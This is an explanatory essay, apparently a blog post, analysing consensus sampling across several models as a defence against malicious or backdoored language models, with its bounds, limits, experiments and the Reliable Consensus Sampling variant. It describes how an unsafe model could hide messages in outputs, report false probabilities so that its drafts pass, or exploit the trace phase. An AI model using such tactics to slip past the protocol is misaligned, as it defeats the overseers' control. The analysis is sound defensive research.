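A system that picked a model at random would emit D a third of the time. Consensus sampling emits it about three times in a million, within the bound of ten in a million. Z is 0.35, so a single attempt fails 65% of the time and ten attempts all fail 1.3% of the time.

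The malicious model causes much of that failure. If model 3 were a copy of model 2 instead, Z would be 0.85. Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on how far unsafe models can raise the abstention rate when most of the models are safe. With two safe models out of three, the rate is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R, where overlap is measured between the two safe models. The overlap here is 0.7, so the limit is 0.65^R, and model 3 raises the rate to that limit. Without a safe majority, the safety bound still holds, but the unsafe models can force the system to abstain every time.

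The protection also limits how much information a malicious model can communicate. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm's output has the same distribution as in a game where the safe models write R responses and the adversary may only choose which one to return, or none. That choice carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 7, the limit is three bits, far too few to encode a credit card number.

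All of this assumes that the system samples from the same distributions whose probabilities it reads. Suppose model 3 always outputs D but returns model 1's probabilities. Every drafted D then passes, because the three models' probabilities for it appear to agree. The operator must therefore do the sampling, as with the stored draft probabilities in speculative sampling.

### Trading abstention against risk

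Kalai and colleagues prove that no other scheme offers a better trade-off between the abstention rate and the worst-case risk ratio. Among schemes that always answer, one repeats consensus sampling until a response passes, which gives each response x probability c(x)/Z. Any other distribution must give some x a higher probability than this. If that x is harmful and the g models least likely to produce it are the safe ones, the risk is more than 1/Z times the safe models' average risk.

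Abstaining reduces the ratio in proportion, so a scheme that answers half the time has half the ratio. A scheme that abstains less often than consensus sampling must therefore have a higher worst-case ratio. This worst case is taken over which models are safe and which responses are harmful, so someone who knew which model to trust could do better by using it alone.

The argument also means that the ratio never exceeds 1/Z, which is 2.9 in the example, even with a million attempts. R is still useful because an operator usually can't compute Z but can be sure of the factor R.

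A bound of ten times the safe models' risk is tolerable only if those models almost never produce the harm. In a talk on the method by Kalai and colleagues, Adam Kalai put the chance of jailbreaking today's models at perhaps 5%, and a tenfold bound is of little use at that rate. He has in mind hidden messages and planted security holes, which he expects an aligned model to be exponentially unlikely to produce.

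### Compared with checking each token

With two models and g = 1, c(x) is the smaller of the two probabilities, as in the method of Vyas and colleagues. The same idea works token by token, so the whole-response and token-level versions can be compared directly. Suppose the draft and verifier probabilities from the A, B, C example apply independently at each of 100 positions. The third column shows the most that any response's probability can rise above its probability under either model.

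| Rule | Chance that one run gives an answer | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Each token, redraft after a rejection | 1 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Each token, stop at the first rejection | 3 × 10^−16 | 1 |
| Whole response, one attempt | 7 × 10^−5 | 1 |
| Whole response, repeat until accepted | 1 | 14,000 |

I estimated the whole-response figures from the overlap of the two models' distributions over complete texts. That overlap is much larger than 0.7^100 because differences at separate tokens can cancel. A response with unusually many A's early on and C's later may be about equally likely under both models, but a token-level check penalises it at every step. At the same level of protection, judging the whole response makes an answer about 200 billion times more likely than checking each token does.

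Even so, a system that answers once in 14,000 attempts is hardly usable. An operator who already knows that the verifier is the trustworthy model would do better with speculative sampling.

### How much real models overlap

Kalai and colleagues describe small overlap as a central limitation, and Vyas and colleagues had found little overlap even between language models trained by the same method. The approach may still work for long texts. Two models may prefer different punctuation, but each tends to continue in whatever style the text has already adopted, so the difference may reduce overlap only once rather than at every comma. Overlap should also be larger for short, constrained answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula.

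The paper suggests increasing the overlap between models by having large models write hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the answer, or by training all the models to stay close to a common distribution. An operator could also multiply the acceptance ratio by 2^L and cap the result at 1, which adds L bits to the bound and makes abstention much rarer.

Their own test of consensus sampling on real outputs used the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two sources drew pictures normally, and a third hid a 20-digit number in each picture. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It returned nothing for 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. For perfect overlap, the formula predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%, and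 the observed rates are consistent with these given only 30 prompts. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but not that independently trained models would agree often enough.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, ran consensus sampling on models that differ more. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B to end every answer with a joke, and also taught one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". They wanted consensus sampling to keep the joke and drop the prefixes, but it returned no response to any of the 64 requests. Almost every complete response begins with a prefix that the other model would hardly ever write, so the two models' distributions barely overlap.

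A token-level rule did much better. It samples each token in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, so it drops the prefix and continues with the answer. It produced the joke in 305 of 320 responses and a prefix in none. This is the redrafting rule from the first row of the table above. It has almost no guarantee over a long response, but it worked well here because the unwanted behaviour was a few tokens that only one model was likely to produce. In another test, the two models had picked up hidden preferences for different animals. Consensus sampling rarely abstained, but its responses retained more of the hidden preferences than those from a token-level rule that uses the original model when the two models disagree.

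Agreement between models doesn't protect against flaws they share. A backdoor planted in one of three models does little, because the attacker would need the same trigger in a second. But some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. Narang and colleagues also measured what happens as a flaw spreads to more models. They combined four models token by token, using a rule that requires the support of three, and trained some of the four on bad medical advice. With one such model, 1 of 80 answers to medical questions was bad. With two, 13 were bad, and with three, 36 were.

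### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Frequent abstention makes a system much less useful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that always answers, first released in December 2025 as Reliable Consensus Sampling. The first R attempts are the same as before, except that the system keeps the rejected responses. If all R fail, it enters a "trace phase", in which it takes the g rejected responses that had the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one for which the m − g highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

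The new bound is

s(H) ≤ R · (average probability of H under the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(H),

where ρ(H) is the chance that the trace phase returns something harmful. Nothing in the proof limits ρ(H), so the guarantee rests on the system seldom getting that far. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* assumes a majority of safe models and argues that Z is then above zero, so that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true for a fixed Z, but the number of attempts needed depends heavily on its size. To bring (1 − Z)^R below one in a million takes 33 attempts when Z = 0.35, and about 200,000 when Z = 7 × 10^−5, as in the 100-token comparison. The assumption that replaces abstention is therefore that the safe models overlap substantially, which is exactly what long responses tend to lack.

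The trace phase can also favour the attacker. In the example with the malicious model 3, the system enters the trace phase 12% of the time when R = 5. If D is one of the two responses considered there, it wins because model 3 gives it a probability of 1. The system therefore emits D at least 2% of the time overall, compared with about three times in a million under ordinary consensus sampling.

Cui and colleagues report that the new version of consensus sampling raised the average "safe rate" from 13% to 77%. The safe rate is the share of requests that end with a response from one of the safe models, so an abstention counts against it, and the original algorithm abstained in 72% to 83% of cases. The share of requests answered by an *unsafe* model also rose, from 8% to 17% with a safe majority and from 16% to 32% when the unsafe models colluded. Cui and colleagues simulated the unsafe models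 by perturbing a safe model's probabilities, and some of the responses may have been harmless. But if an abstention counts as safe, the new version roughly doubled the exposure to unsafe models.
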